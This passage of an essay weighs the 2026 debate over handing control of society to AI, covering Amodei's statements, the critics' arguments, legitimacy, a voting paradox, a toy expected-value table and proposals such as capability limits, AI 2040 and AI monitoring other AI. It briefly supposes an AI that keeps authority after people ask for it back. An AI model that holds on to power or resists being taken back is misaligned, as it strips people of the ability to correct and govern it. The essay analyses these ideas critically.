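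Amodei answered Axios the same day. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he said that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that having it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is clearly desirable in many cases, partly because this would save many lives. He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including AI that develops more powerful systems by itself. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

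Mowshowitz found that this matched everything he knew Amodei had said in public. He also thought the original story was uncharitable, because anyone who asks an AI agent to write a program has already handed it some decisions. Connor Williams was not persuaded, and in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) says it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Parekh mentions one of these, a 2025 interview in which the co-founder Tom Brown said he expected a "handoff".

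Williams attributes to Amodei the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its future to some all-powerful AI. None of the statements that Mills collected goes that far, and most are about tasks. The one about distributing resources comes closest, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but Amodei offered it as one possibility. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for this during the current phase of AI development, because present models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This leaves open what Anthropic would want once it trusted its models, and Williams is worried about that later period.

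Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is sensible, but it gets harder to apply as the tasks become more important. Driving a car is clearly a task and making the law is clearly government, but setting interest rates or deciding who gets a kidney is both. Automating enough tasks could also amount to installing a government nobody voted for. For each task, it would help to ask who could take it back from the AI, and how.

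### The argument for handover in steps

Nobody in the dispute sets out the whole argument for handover as a list of premises, but it needs something like these:

1. AI will make better decisions than people about how to run society.
2. People can verify that the AI is good, so that it will keep deciding in their interest.
3. Whoever makes better decisions should have the authority to make them.
4. People could take that authority back, or would never need to.

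**Better decisions.** Supporters often begin with self-driving cars. Once the statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This works because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Many political questions have no such agreed measure, and for some there may be no answer to what the public wants. Suppose a city has money to spare, and three equally large groups of citizens rank the options like this:

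| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Lower taxes | A hospital | A park |
| **Group 2** | A hospital | A park | Lower taxes |
| **Group 3** | A park | Lower taxes | A hospital |

Suppose two thirds of a city's citizens prefer lower taxes to a hospital, two thirds prefer a hospital to a park, and two thirds prefer a park to lower taxes. Whichever option the city chooses, two thirds of its citizens would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and no amount of intelligence removes it. A superintelligence would have to choose for reasons of its own. Human governments face the same problem, so it does not show that they would choose better than a superintelligence, but it does support Zhou's claim that humanity has no single will for an AI to carry out.

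AI may also fail to improve government because of how governments use it. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, the added capacity from AI may produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. An agency that wanted a bridge for political reasons could have AI write a thousand-page study supporting the project within hours. Broughel was responding to Nick Caputo, who is more optimistic about AI in the bureaucracy but agrees that agencies need the right incentives.

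A full handover to AI might remove the agencies and their incentives, but a company or a government would have to train the AI, and they have incentives too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly deny that AGI holds out the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They also call it a scandal that Vinge's dream of the 1990s still shapes debate. That complaint is less convincing now than when they published it in May 2026, because AI has since done much of what sceptics thought fanciful.

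A sufficiently capable AI would quite likely make better decisions than people about many things, including some that governments now decide badly. Supporters of handing over control have a strong case as long as they limit it to questions where people agree on what counts as a better decision.

People may have no reliable way to confirm that an AI is aligned, and Teslo asks how anyone could determine it. Alexander's condition is that "we" determine it "to our own satisfaction", which also leaves open who "we" are. The engineers who built the AI might be satisfied long before anybody else, especially if a rival company was about to finish its own. The standard should also depend on how much power the AI would get. A biased guardian could do a lot of damage, but people could still oppose it with their own parliaments and armies. A godlike AI would have to be aligned the first time, because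 people would have no such means of opposing it.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund points out that being right does not by itself give someone authority over others. Your cousin may be much better with money than you, but this doesn't entitle her to take over your bank account. She needs your permission, or at least some reason besides her skill.

Supporters of handover can find a reply in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its instructions than when they rely on their own judgement. A doctor's instructions about medicine pass this test, and those of a good enough AI might pass it in many fields. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.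 Most people would put marriage in that group. A society's general direction plausibly belongs there too, and Amodei seems to think something similar about the cases in which he wants people to stay in charge.

Alexander's comparison with services has a weakness here. A plumber who does bad work can't stop you from hiring another. But the state makes rules that people must obey, including the rules about who may provide services and how to replace the government. People could automate tax collection and still treat it as a service, because a legislature could go back to the old method. If AI also held the power to decide whether to go back, people would no longer be its customers in any useful sense.

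Existing governments rule people who never consented to them, so Teslo cannot demand that everyone agree to a handover for it to be legitimate. She can reasonably ask for more than a decision by a few companies. A majority vote would be better, but it would still bind everyone born afterwards, who could never vote to undo it.

**Taking back authority.** If people could take back authority whenever they wanted, they would still be in control, and the arrangement would be more like an independent central bank than a handover in Alexander's strongest sense. If they could not, they would need to be very sure that the AI was good before handing over authority. A rough calculation can show how sure they would need to be. Suppose the choice affects the next century, and each year is worth 100 points under a good AI, 60 under human control, and 0 under a bad AI. People can either hand over authority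 now or wait ten years, find out for certain whether the AI is good, and hand over only if it is.

| Assumption | Hand over now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance that the AI is good | 8,000 | 8,880 |
| 98% chance that the AI is good | 9,800 | 9,528 |
| 80% chance, but one chance in five that the wait ends in disaster | 8,000 | 7,224 |

In the first case, waiting gives 10 × 60 points for the first ten years and 90 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60) for the rest. Without a risk of disaster, people should wait unless they are at least 94% sure the AI is good. The last row shows why some people who dislike handover accept it anyway. Waiting looks dangerous if they expect somebody else to build a worse AI soon.

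The points are invented, and ten years might not settle whether an AI was good. The calculation also counts self-determination only through the 60 points, so Teslo and Zhou might reject it altogether. But it does identify a disagreement about how dangerous it would be to wait, which their arguments about consent don't address.

Supporters could also say that a good AI would return authority if people asked. Zhou hopes for something like this when he writes that a machine might remember people's objections and "hand the pen right back". But an AI that people had asked to arrange the world as it saw fit might sincerely judge that they were better off without that authority, and keeping it would then be consistent with their original request.

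### Proposals for keeping control

OpenAI says that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit its capability relative to people. The company proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. It also refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented that this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

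Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its surprise at that word is −log₂ p, and

perplexity = 2^(average surprise).

Suppose the next three words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. It is a convenient measure of progress because anyone with access to the model and the text can calculate it. But it doesn't directly measure how far AI is ahead of people in the ways that matter for control. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models, which posed no threat to human control, already predicted the next word better than humans did.

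Downes has a point, because a limit that rises whenever a company demonstrates its safeguards sets no final ceiling. It could still slow companies down a great deal if an independent judge sometimes rejected the safeguards. A limit relative to people could also rise for a good reason, if people became better at supervising AI. The proposal therefore depends mostly on who judges the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which would make it hard for any country to accept a rejection.

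"AI 2040: Plan A", by several prominent people in AI safety, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and handing over control afterwards. Teslo calls it the most concrete account of a handover. People would keep control until then and prepare to give it up. This is the option of waiting in the calculation above, and a supporter would say that it meets the demand for verification much better than a handover in 2027 would. It does less to meet Teslo's demand for consent, although people would have more than a decade to argue about the handover and perhaps refuse it.

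Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Requiring humans to always keep control rules out the handover planned in AI 2040, but principles are easier to agree on than a limit because they commit countries to less. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

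Other proposals are more modest. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wants governments to require companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated. Parekh hopes for billions of AI systems that work for eight billion people instead of one or two that run everything. This would avoid a single ruler, but people can gradually lose influence even without one.

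Mowshowitz thinks that if people build superintelligence, none of the alternatives to handover would work. As far as he can tell, each either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover or anything at least as bad is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". He says that most leaders of AI companies know people don't want a handover, have no better solution, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that they and their AI will think of something.

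His best example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control. Barak would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak says this will fail on the present course. The plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

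Mowshowitz is probably right that the alternatives are unstable if there is no limit on capability, since whoever keeps people in charge may fall behind whoever doesn't. But his position and OpenAI's are closer than they look. A superintelligence is by definition far more capable than the best humans, so a strict enough limit relative to people would mean not building one. A loose limit would allow superintelligence, and Mowshowitz's objection would apply in full. Not building superintelligence is no easier to enforce than a strict limit, because both depend on rivals being able to check on each other. Mowshowitz does not claim to have solved this, and writes that it would be really good for someone to come up with a better plan.

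### What the public thinks

Williams calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the general public, and politicians have begun to notice. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Handover has more support among people who work on AI. Teslo estimates that some version of it is supported by 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies, and by a larger share of people in core roles inside them. Her figures do not come from a survey.

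Polls of the public have mostly asked about AI in general:

- AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) asked American adults about the pace of development. 64% said it was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was too slow.
- A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival. 73% were somewhat or very concerned.
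- Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys that asked Americans for their overall view in different ways. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.
- Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* asked people in 32 countries whether AI made them excited or nervous. Those in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and those in Europe and North America more nervous.

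None of these questions is about handover. Someone might think that AI is developing too fast and still prefer an honest AI to the politicians they have, and someone excited about AI might want it only as a tool. The answers do suggest that a handover soon would lack the consent of most Americans, and the differences between regions make it unlikely that the whole world would agree to one at the same time. To find out what people think of handover, a pollster would have to ask separately about an AI that could only veto unconstitutional laws and one that made all the laws, and about each with and without a way for voters to dismiss it.
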